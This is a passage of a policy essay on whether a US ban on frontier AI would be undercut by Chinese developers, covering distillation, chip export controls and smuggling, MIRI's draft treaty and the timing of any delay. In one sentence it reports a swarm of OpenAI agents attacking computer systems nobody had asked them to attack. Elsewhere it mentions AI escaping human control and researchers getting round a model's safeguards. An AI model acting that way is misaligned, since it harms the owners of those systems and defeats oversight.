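The most detailed public evidence comes from Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026). Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job notices and government documents, and found that Chinese organisations were using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways, partly to offset tighter limits on chips. It warns that this could undercut the chip controls by letting Chinese developers draw on their American rivals' capabilities. A former ByteDance researcher cited by Anthropic said that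 Chinese developers use distillation as a shortcut to avoid investing in their own training data. None of this shows how much of China's progress comes from distillation, and Anthropic names access to restricted American chips as another reason that Chinese developers have kept up.

Anthropic's forecast gives a rough idea of how much American chips and models together are worth to Chinese developers. It argues that if the United States closed off both distillation and the evasion of chip controls, it might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Suppose the lead starts at six months and the change takes two years:

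if the lead grows to 12 months: Chinese pace = (24 − 6) ÷ 24 = 75 percent of the American pace

if the lead grows to 24 months: Chinese pace = (24 − 18) ÷ 24 = 25 percent of the American pace

Anthropic may overstate the effect of the controls it wants. But even by its figures, Chinese developers would keep advancing without American help. If American companies stopped, Chinese developers would close the six-month gap in 8 to 24 months.

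### How strong the contrast with 1807 is

An American ban should hold back Chinese developers in a way that the British ban never held back Portuguese slavers, because Chinese developers depend more on their American rivals. The Portuguese did not need British know-how or money.

The contrast is weaker than it first appears, because Brazilian merchants did use Lancashire cotton, which Parliament let them keep buying. An American ban would affect Chinese developers similarly if it left the most useful American products on sale. The data centre moratorium bill would leave existing models online, so Chinese companies could continue to distil them. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act might force American companies to shut those models down, and Chinese developers could then distil only from answers they had already stored.

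The slave trade to Cuba is a closer match. Cuban merchants had depended on British and American slavers, but that dependence delayed them by less than ten years. However, they only had to learn to do what others had done for centuries. Chinese developers could catch up with the last American model by copying, but would then have to work out for themselves how to build a better one.

Few people doubt the ability of developers in China. Even the policy paper, which advocates slowing them down, credits Chinese companies with world-class researchers and real innovations. It argues that finding better methods also takes a great deal of compute, since researchers must run many experiments to learn which ideas work. The contrast with 1807 is therefore fairly strong for progress beyond today's American models, but weak for matching them.

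### What would speed them up

A ban that took American models off the market would send their customers elsewhere, most obviously to Chinese models, many of which are already far cheaper. The new income would help Chinese companies, which have less revenue and capital than American ones. A company that publishes its model for anyone to copy earns little from many of its users, but Anthropic reports that Chinese developers have begun to keep their best models to themselves. Serving new customers would also take chips that the companies could have used for training. The United States could keep Chinese models out of its own market, but it would have much less influence over customers in Brazil or Indonesia.

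Chinese developers would also find it easier to hire. Wang writes that many Chinese researchers work in the United States for the higher salaries, the talented colleagues and the much greater access to compute. A ban would remove most of these attractions. Researchers who returned to China would bring knowledge of methods that American companies have never published. But they would have to share a small supply of chips, which would limit how much they could help.

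American companies would also need fewer chips, so more might reach Chinese buyers or the data centres abroad that Chinese companies rent. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart and that this may make its research about 1.9 times as fast. That is roughly the square root of 3.5. If the same relationship holds for Chinese developers, and they gained the use of a tenth of American compute, with the countries starting at nine to one:

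Chinese compute: 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 times its present level

research speed: √1.9 ≈ 1.4 times its present level

Gaining a tenth of American compute would therefore speed up Chinese research by about 40 percent. This is the largest possible gain and the one the American government could do most to prevent, by keeping its controls on chip sales. If American companies could still run their existing models, they would use many of the chips to serve customers, so fewer would become available.

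Prestige is harder to measure. Chinese developers would have a chance to build the world's most capable models for the first time, and Anthropic says that the government has already put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips. But Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that Chinese developers compete on other kinds of progress, because of the industry's constraints and official priorities. One of those priorities is using AI throughout the economy, and a cheap model is often good enough for that, so some of the new money might go to products rather than frontier models.

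### What would slow them down

Losing new American models would hurt Chinese developers. They could no longer distil each new release. Their researchers, who use American models for tasks such as writing code, would have to fall back on weaker Chinese ones. Developers would also no longer learn from new American products what is possible. A company with little compute can't run many failed experiments, so it gains a lot from knowing which ideas have worked for others.

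Published research would probably matter less. The leading American companies already keep most of their best methods secret, and universities might keep publishing, depending on how a court interpreted the ban.

An American ban might also ease Beijing's worry that a rival with better AI would gain a military or economic advantage, a worry that drives both countries. It would do less to ease the pressure on Chinese companies, because dozens of them would still be competing with one another, and one that slowed down alone would lose customers to the others.

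### The call to pace the frontier

*What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment article, traces how Chinese officials and researchers responded when leaders of American AI companies called for slower development in the summer and autumn of 2026. In June and July, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies said that safety might require a deliberate slowdown. The Chinese press gave these statements some coverage, and a research centre at Fudan University described Anthropic's proposal for a coordinated pause and the strict limitations on it. The Chinese government made no official statement.

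That changed on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that safety work needed time to catch up. His reasons were that AI was advancing drastically faster because it was helping to build its own successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

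Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits to the rate of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian countries. His proposal was much weaker than the ban Sanders and Casar want, since he wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. He also argued that American companies could slow down only as far as their lead over China allowed. To protect that lead, he asked Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on distillation.

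Elon Musk and Sam Altman supported the call for a slowdown, but President Trump rejected it. He told reporters that the United States was leading China in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Three days after the essay, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that the country would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium. Johnson's argument resembles Sir Charles Pole's warning in 1807 that the enemy would take up the slave trade.

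China's first official responses were hostile. A foreign ministry spokesman accused Amodei of fearmongering, and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War script". Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that the commerce ministry saw the essay as further proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony in AI".

Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, told the Global Times that Amodei was trying to slow China down while admitting that he would eventually need its cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out to the newspaper that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Two days later, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reported in the same newspaper that Chinese experts saw little difference between Americans who wanted to slow AI development and those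 who did not, because both wanted to contain China.

Sheehan and Zhuang note that most of these attacks concerned what Amodei had said about China rather than pacing itself. The Communist Party will always answer an attack on itself before a policy proposal. Outside the state media, they found more scepticism than rejection. Some Chinese commentators doubted Amodei's motives and others doubted that the plan could work, both common reactions in the United States too. In conversations, some influential members of China's AI policy community said they were increasingly worried about the risks of frontier AI and interested in pacing as one response.

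Chinese diplomats soon sounded friendlier as well. President Xi visited the United States in late September, and the two governments held their first AI dialogue during the visit. Afterward, the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, said that they should install "guardrails and brakes" together rather than engage in an arms race. ChinaTechNews.com's *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026) reports that he also urged Washington not to divide the world over AI.

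The episode is only indirect evidence about a ban, because Amodei proposed to slow down and hold China back at the same time. An American ban without chip controls would remove the main Chinese objection but make it easier for Chinese developers to get the chips that American companies no longer bought. Beijing would probably denounce the export ban in the data centre moratorium bill in much the same terms as it denounced Amodei's plan.

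### Would China race on?

Those who expect China to keep developing frontier AI argue mainly from its incentives. Anthropic says in its policy paper that China's armed forces already see AI as a way to overtake the American military. John Strand, a security expert quoted by TechRadar, thinks that both countries have enormous reasons to continue, and that slowing down works only if each side believes the other will do the same. No Chinese official has publicly offered to slow down if the United States does. Britain's experience after 1807 also supports this view, since its example did little to shame other countries into giving up the slave trade.

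Several American writers are less worried, but their arguments concern a slowdown, not a ban. Abu Baker thinks that American companies could pause for about a month without losing their lead. Parrack argues that the United States could match China's research speed with a fraction of its own compute and use the rest for safety and for running models for customers. Both plans depend on American companies continuing or resuming research. If a ban stopped that research, Chinese developers would catch up, however many chips American companies still owned.

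The better argument that China would slow down is that its developers depend on American chips and models. If the American government kept chips from them and existing American models went offline, Chinese developers' new customers and returning researchers would probably not make up for the loss. Chinese progress would then be slower than without the ban, and leakage would be negative. If the chips reached China, leakage could be large. Chip policy therefore matters more to the outcome than anything Chinese officials have said about pacing.

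China might also decide to restrict frontier AI for its own reasons. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, quotes a Chinese expert who says no winner can escape the risks of AI. The government has already shut down one industry that China led, when it banned Bitcoin mining in 2021. But officials see far more strategic value in AI than they saw in mining, and they would be deciding just as Chinese companies were about to take the lead.

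## Chip controls and treaties: reaching AI development abroad

An American ban would not bind developers in China. To stop foreign slave traders, Britain signed treaties that let its navy search other countries' ships, and in 1850 it sent warships into Brazilian harbours. The United States also has a tool that Britain lacked, because foreign developers need chips that are hard to get without American permission.

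### How American export rules reach foreign companies

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips, and they depend on one another. Nvidia designs most of the chips but owns no factories. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the chips with machines from American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers. Two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make most of the high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy.

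The American government can restrict Nvidia's exports directly. Under its foreign direct product rule, it also claims control over chips that foreign factories make with American technology, software or machinery. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses some of these, so a chip that a Chinese company designs and TSMC makes may need an American licence even though it never enters the United States. A factory that ignored the rule would risk losing access to American machines, parts and software.

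A Chinese company could try to order chips through a front company, so factories must check their customers. A factory has to presume that an advanced chip is restricted unless the American government trusts the designer or the factory can show that it isn't. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the latest rules, explains that in November the Commerce Department narrowed the ways a factory can show this.

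The United States needs its allies' help to restrict sales of chipmaking machines. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that some senators want to compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers.

### China's own chips

Foreign suppliers would struggle to replace American chips. The main alternative supplier is Huawei, and it can't make nearly enough. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's are also much faster. Measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips that would do the same work, the gap is far wider:

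880,000 ÷ 23,000,000 = about 4 percent

Memory is Huawei's main problem. Its best chip of 2025 contained Korean memory and processors made by TSMC, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's stockpile of foreign parts to run out this year. If Huawei used only Chinese memory, its output could stay at about 1 percent of Nvidia's until 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories supplied in 2028, it would reach only about 11 percent. By then its slower processors would also hold it back, since Chinese factories can't buy the machines that print the smallest circuits.

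### Smuggled and rented chips

Smuggling gives China more compute than its factories and lawful imports provide. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates in two ways how many chips had been smuggled in by the end of 2025. The first method adds up the cases in indictments and press reports, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling, assuming that only about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by the size of their orders.

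The two methods gave medians of roughly 530,000 and 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The combined estimate equals about a third of China's compute but only 3 percent of the world's. The range is wide mainly because investigators catch an unknown share of the smuggling.

Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion of them to China.

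Until November 2026, Chinese companies could also lawfully rent American chips in other countries, as Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly did in Southeast Asia. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November, exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if they know that it will provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure that American rules use for a chip's power. One H100 counts for 15,840 units:

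12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 = about 760 H100s

Frontier training runs take many thousands of chips, so the rule covers the rentals large enough for them. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, so it is too early to judge the rule's effect.

The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the government regards as likely smuggling routes. Buyers headquartered in the United States are mostly exempt. This exemption makes sense while the aim is to keep chips from China, but after an American ban it would still let an American company ship chips to its own data centre in Malaysia.

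Relations with China have affected how strictly the government enforces the controls. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to the company. President Trump suggested that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. The Commerce Department does not seem to have been in charge of the November rule, which the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote, according to the department's export control bureau (BIS 2026).

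### Have the controls worked?

The controls have clearly limited China's compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI computing power at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, and says it had been falling. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts smuggled and rented chips too and puts the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, an eighth of the world's compute. Those figures suggest that smuggling and renting have replaced a good part of the compute China lost to the controls, but far from all of it.

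The effect on Chinese models is harder to establish. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London research institute Chatham House, accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' compute, but argues that better algorithms can make up for scarce chips and points to DeepSeek's strong, cheap models. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) goes further, arguing that the controls pushed China to build a cheaper and more self-sufficient industry, and that the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed while the controls were in force.

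The narrowing gap is weak evidence that the controls failed. Like the before-and-after ratio for the slave trade, it doesn't show what would have happened without the policy. Chinese developers also used smuggled and rented chips and learned from American models, so the gap doesn't reflect the effect of the controls alone.

Some of the shortage is now China's own choice. The United States allows licensed sales of Nvidia's second-tier chip, the H200, which is better than the Chinese chips available to developers. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that Beijing discouraged companies from buying it to build up demand for Chinese chips. In November Bessent confirmed that orders had been few, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If Chinese developers have to rely on Huawei for longer, their progress will probably be slower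 in the short run, but American controls will constrain them less later.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026

The United States has also applied export controls to AI models. On 12 June 2026, Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any "foreign person". This included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser 2026). Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way round the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive had told Bessent about it. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June, or 1 July by some accounts.

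The government based the order on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under the law's "deemed export" rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner counts as an export even inside the United States. It is unsettled whether these rules apply to a model on American servers. According to a Harvard Law Review analysis cited by Rasser, the software never leaves the country when a foreigner types a question into such a model. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, one of Anthropic's customers, sued, arguing that no law gave the government the power to issue the order.

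The order shows that a president can take a model off the market in a day, without a vote in Congress. But it did not stop Anthropic from training new models, and it depended on a disputed reading of the law. The rule of November 2026 also removed the export category that the Biden administration had created for model weights, so a government that wanted to keep a banned model's weights in the country would have to rely on broader powers.

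Graylin and Rosenwasser describe a quick reaction abroad. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, released its open-weight GLM-5.2 the next day, and the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen a day later. Sakana, a Japanese company, advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers to use open-weight models so that nobody could cut off their access.

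These reactions came from companies and one city, not from allied governments. Models take time to train, so work on the releases must have been well under way before 12 June, and only their timing and advertising could have been a response.

Many users had already turned to Chinese models. On OpenRouter, which routes users' requests to different models, Chinese open-weight models went from less than 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. Price probably explains much of this. Without figures for the weeks before and after 12 June, nobody can say how many people switched because of the order. Eighteen days was also a short time for a company to replace a model its software depended on. A permanent ban would give customers more reason and more time to switch.

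### A draft treaty

Export controls can slow foreign developers, but stopping them would take an international agreement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone, has drafted one. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain why MIRI's governance team thinks every country would have to take part. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that the next closest developer might catch up a couple of years into a pause by both countries.

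Under one proposed agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Developers would have to get approval and accept monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would start at a tenth of the threshold for the pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. DeepSeek-R1, an older Chinese model, took about four times as much computation as the limit would allow. People could keep using existing models.

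The limits would be impossible to enforce if governments did not know where the chips were. Members would therefore have to place any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored site. The choice of 16 makes sense when one works out how long such a group would take to reach the two thresholds at full speed:

16 × 990 trillion = 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second

10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) = about 630,000 seconds, or a week

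10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) = about 63 million seconds, or two years

Someone with 16 hidden chips could therefore do a run that needed approval, but would take two years to reach the banned range.

Better algorithms would weaken these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After five years, a training run of 10²⁴ operations could achieve what takes 243 times as much computation today. They would therefore also ban research that makes frontier AI more capable or efficient. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but think inspectors could police this ban through interviews and whistleblowers, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

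*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier text from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book by MIRI's leaders, gives more detail on enforcement. If members suspected a hidden site, a majority of a 15-member council could order an inspection, and the country concerned would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Countries outside the treaty would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the machines for making them. As a last resort, members could sabotage a project through cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy them by military force, whether or not the country had joined the treaty. The later paper puts the United States and China in charge instead of the council, which is more realistic about who could enforce such rules.

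Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments are not yet willing to sign anything like this, so they also propose starting with smaller steps to build trust and share information.

### MIRI's model of a defensive coalition

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to a wartime alliance to explain why rivals would accept such demanding terms. Britain and the Soviet Union fought together against Germany, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to resist Japan. Britain and France were allies in the Crimean War 39 years after the Napoleonic Wars and nine years after their quarrel over searching slave ships. MIRI prefers this model to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which lets some countries keep weapons while stopping others from getting them. MIRI's agreement would also bind the countries that are already ahead in AI.

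Under the model, a government might accept limits because it would benefit from them, even if no one could pay it to accept them. Spain gained nothing directly when slavers stopped carrying captives to Cuba, but China would share the benefit if nobody built an AI that escaped human control. In this respect, an AI treaty might be easier to agree on than Britain's treaties were.

But Stalin already knew that Germany was a threat when he allied with Churchill, because Germany had invaded the Soviet Union. Neither Washington nor Beijing treats superintelligence as that kind of threat, and Trump says that whoever wins it wins. MIRI concedes that people could object that the threat is neither clear nor external, but expects it to become clearer over time. Unless governments come to see superintelligence as a threat, the comparison with the wartime alliance gives them no reason to join.

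### Could a country hide a large data centre?

A government that signed a treaty might still secretly train frontier models, and how easily it could do so depends on the size of the training run. The table shows roughly how many H100s a developer would need to finish a run in 100 days, assuming each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second and uses 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling.

| Training run (operations) | H100s needed | Power (megawatts) |
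|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 116 | 0.17 |
| 10²⁵ | 1,160 | 1.7 |
| 10²⁶ | 11,600 | 17 |
| 10²⁷ | 116,000 | 174 |

These are minimum figures because chips in a real run spend some time waiting for data. A site for the largest run would use as much electricity as a city and need a large cooling plant. Satellites could photograph the construction and detect the heat, and the power company would know about the demand. Scher and colleagues think large secret government sites probably don't exist yet, but warn that governments may build them.

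A site for the smallest run could fit in an ordinary office building. One Chinese dealer told reporters that companies bought 200 to 300 smuggled chips at a time, which would be enough for a run at the treaty's upper limit. A low limit would cover more of the dangerous work, but inspectors would therefore have to find small groups of chips as well as large buildings.

Counting chips can show that some are missing, but not where they went. Journalists reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had recorded servers holding the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. China would also be harder to inspect than Singapore or Malaysia, because foreign investigators could not visit without its permission.

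Finding a large data centre also doesn't reveal what its owner is using it for. The MIRI team therefore wants inspectors to have continuing access to the chips, at least until engineers can build tamper-resistant monitoring into them. Inspectors might check whether an operator described a job honestly by rerunning it on their own machines.

China already has enough compute for any run in the table. ChinaTalk estimates that it has 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about 24 times what the largest run needs, although many companies share those chips and some are abroad. Chip controls can limit how many experiments Chinese developers run and how many customers they serve, but they can't rule out a single very large run if the government pools the chips.

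### Talks between the United States and China

Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, have met three times in 2026, most recently in Shenzhen on 19 November. They have discussed AI but have not agreed to limit its development.

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in September (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). At the summit, the two governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Both also promised a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to their announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

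The White House calls these talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese government calls them the "AI Dialogue". Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the American name does not mean that the talks are about superintelligence as Sanders and Casar use the term in their bill.

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that officials had planned a session at the Shenzhen meeting to share methods of testing AI and set up the channel for serious incidents. Afterwards, according to AsiaOne, Bessent instead described an agreement between Trump and Xi that a human should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. He said this had nothing to do with competition, and that American companies needed to keep their lead as a defence against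 dangerous Chinese models. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

These agreements could reduce the risk of accidents or misunderstandings, but they don't let either country inspect the other's data centres. The powers at Vienna condemned the slave trade in 1815, though they gave nobody the right to search ships, whereas the United States and China have not declared that anyone should stop frontier development. The November chip rule took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, so the United States was increasing its pressure on Chinese developers while the two governments talked.

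### Britain's tools against a stronger rival

Inspectors of data centres would need the other country's consent, as the British navy did to search foreign ships after *Le Louis*. The slave trade also suggests that early agreements will have gaps. Spain's first treaty with Britain did not cover slave ships with no captives aboard. MIRI's draft treaty would avoid the equivalent gap, because an undeclared group of chips would break it even if nobody had trained anything on them.

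Slavers escaped the treaties by changing flags, and AI developers could try to move to a country that had not signed. Britain could not stop Portuguese or American owners from getting ships, but members of a chip treaty could refuse to sell chips to non-members. That would make moving much harder, at least while the main chipmaking countries all belonged. If China stayed out, its own factories would be enough to undermine this.

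The mixed commissions could not punish the owners of slave ships, and the international agency in MIRI's draft would have a similar limit. It could order more inspections or make a country give up chips, but each country would punish its own researchers. A government that secretly supported a project would be unlikely to prosecute the people working on it.

Britain also paid Spain to cooperate and got very little in return. The United States could offer China chips or access to American models. Unlike a lump sum, it could cut these off if China broke the agreement, though China would keep any chips already delivered. But the weak demand for H200s suggests that Beijing does not value American chips enough to give up much for them.

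Coercion worked best on countries such as Brazil, which could not sustain a long conflict with Britain. The United States can similarly put economic pressure on a country such as Malaysia by controlling its supply of chips. It could not safely send forces against a data centre in China, which has nuclear weapons and refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, metals that many industries need. Chip controls can put pressure on China without entering its territory, but China could respond by cutting off supplies of its own.

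China is much more like nineteenth-century France or the United States than like Brazil. France withdrew from its search agreement, and the United States refused an effective one for decades. Britain could not force either country to accept searches.

France later enforced its own ban without British searches, and China could likewise stop frontier development on its own, without admitting American inspectors. But Britain had ships off the African coast and officials in Cuba and Brazil who could see whether slavers were still operating, while the United States would find it much harder to see what Chinese developers were training.

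## Whether a ban that leaks still reduces the harm

Even with chip controls, some frontier development would probably continue in China after an American ban. How much that matters depends on the kind of harm the ban's supporters want to prevent.

Each slaving voyage did its own harm, so a ban that leaked could still reduce the total. If the before-and-after ratio of 68 percent were the true leakage, then for every 100 people whom British ships stopped carrying, other ships would have carried 68 more, and the ban would have spared 32. The ratio is only a rough guide, but any leakage below 100 percent means that the ban spared some people.

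Unlike the harm of the slave trade, the main harm that Sanders and Casar fear from AI could come from a single system. They want to ban superintelligence because one system that escaped human control could endanger everyone. If they are right, the harm would come from the first developer to cross some threshold of capability, even if many others had stopped short of it. MIRI writes that one reckless project outside an agreement could "nullify the caution and sacrifice" of every country inside it.

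Suppose ten companies are training frontier models and a ban stops nine of them. If the tenth was in the lead, the ban does not change when a company first crosses the threshold. If the tenth was five years behind, the ban delays that crossing by about five years. Leakage is zero in both cases, so assessing this kind of harm requires knowing when someone will cross the threshold and who it will be.

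### How much delay a ban buys

The numbers in this example are invented. A leading country is 24 months from the threshold, and a follower is 9 months behind it, so at the leader's pace the follower needs 24 + 9 = 33 months. Without a ban, the leader crosses first, after 24 months. If a ban stops the leader completely, the date depends on what the follower does:

| Follower's pace after the ban | Months until it crosses | Delay gained (months) |
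|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 33 | 9 |
| 25 percent faster | 33 ÷ 1.25 = 26.4 | 2.4 |
| 25 percent slower | 33 ÷ 0.75 = 44 | 20 |

The ban causes no delay if the follower speeds up by 37.5 percent (33 ÷ 24 = 1.375), and a larger speedup brings the crossing forward. Chinese developers might speed up by about 40 percent if they gained access to a tenth of American compute, so a failure of chip controls could cancel the ban's whole benefit.

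A follower that relies on copying would probably not slow down evenly. It could take the usual 9 months to match the leader's last model and lose speed only when it had to go further on its own:

9 + (24 ÷ 0.75) = 41 months, a delay of 17 months

MIRI doubts that a halt by the leader alone would be enough, because the country in second place would catch up and carry on. In the example, the follower also catches up eventually, but the delay ranges from 2 to 20 months. MIRI thinks that making superintelligence safe may take years, so even 20 months might be too short.

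### When to use the lead

A temporary pause shortens the leader's lead. If the leader stops for six months and the follower keeps its pace, the leader crosses the threshold at month 30 and its lead falls from nine months to three. Pausing for longer than nine months doesn't delay the first crossing any further, because the follower crosses at month 33 anyway.

Some people who take the danger seriously therefore want to save the pause for later. Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Sanders had quoted in support of a pause, objected that pausing now would increase the risk of an AI takeover. "Pause to do what?" he asked. He would support a pause used to make sure that AI systems about to dramatically speed up AI research were well monitored and shared their makers' aims. He also warned that computing infrastructure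 would keep building up during a global halt. The data centre moratorium would deal with part of that problem.

Waiting has a weakness, since nobody knows where the threshold is. A country that plans to pause at month 20 will cross it before pausing if it turns out to be at month 15. Progress may also speed up. Reason cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. If the leader's pace doubled, its 24 months would become 12.

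### Who crosses first

A ban that stops the leader also hands the first crossing to someone else. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of disaster is 20 percent if the leader crosses at month 24 and 30 percent if a less careful follower crosses then. Suppose also that each month of delay lowers the chance by one percentage point, because safety research advances. Without a ban the chance is 20 percent. With one, it is:

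follower keeps its pace: 30 − 9 = 21 percent

follower speeds up: 30 − 2.4 = 27.6 percent

follower slows down: 30 − 20 = 10 percent

People who disagree about a ban often disagree about these inputs. Someone who thinks superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it, would count any delay as a gain. Someone who trusts American companies much more than Chinese ones would need a long delay to make up for Chinese companies taking the lead.

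Others have military reasons to care which country crosses first. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, gives reasons to doubt that a temporary lead is worth much. It describes a contest with no finish line, which the United States or China could win for good only by conquering the other, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening to annihilate it. If so, falling behind for a while would harm the United States less than opponents of a ban suggest. That argument is weaker if the leader's AI can improve itself much faster than the follower's, since a short lead could then become a very long one.

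### Harms that grow with use

Sanders also wants to prevent harms that don't depend on anyone crossing a threshold. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports a Senate speech in which he named threats to jobs, privacy, democracy and children's emotional well-being, as well as to the future of humanity. The first four grow with the number of people and companies using AI, so a partial reduction in use would still help, as a partial reduction in the slave trade did.

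A ban that leaks could still reduce job losses. If American AI would have replaced 100 workers, and employers replace 40 of them with foreign AI after a ban, the ban has saved 60 jobs. A country can restrict foreign AI services in its own market, which gives it more control over this leakage than over foreign research. But the ban has to reduce the use of AI to save those jobs. If it stopped only new training runs, employers could still use the models they already have, which could replace many workers.

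Misuse is harder to classify. Each cyberattack does separate harm, so preventing some of them helps. But once a strong open-weight model is published in any country, attackers around the world can use it, and nobody can recall it. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* reports that Chinese hackers have already used an open-weight program against Taiwanese government websites. For misuse, the first publication of a dangerous model therefore matters more than the number of companies still training models.

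Defenders need AI too, and the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that a pause would take away their technological lead and eventually let attackers catch up. The risk is greatest under the Sanders and Casar bill, which might ban the models that defenders already use. Defenders would keep those models under a ban on new training alone, but developers abroad would eventually build models as good.

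Some limits on AI are worth having whatever other countries do, so leakage is not much of an objection to them. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* gives the example of human control over lethal force, since a country benefits from controlling its own weapons even if its rival doesn't. It contrasts such limits with a freeze on development, which fails as soon as one side suspects the other of cheating.

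### Objections to a ban by one country

Even campaigners against superintelligence disagree about data centres. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour explain why ControlAI opposes a US-only ban on building them. They argue that companies would spend the money on better algorithms instead. By an estimate they cite, OpenAI's early model GPT-2 may have cost about $43,000 to train, while an equivalent now costs about $73. Companies could also train models at the sites they already have, or build abroad. Because data centres and today's AI systems have military, scientific and economic uses, Leahy and Alfour call a ban by one country "unilateral disarmament".

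The moratorium bill's ban on exporting AI equipment answers part of the point about building abroad. It does nothing about algorithms.

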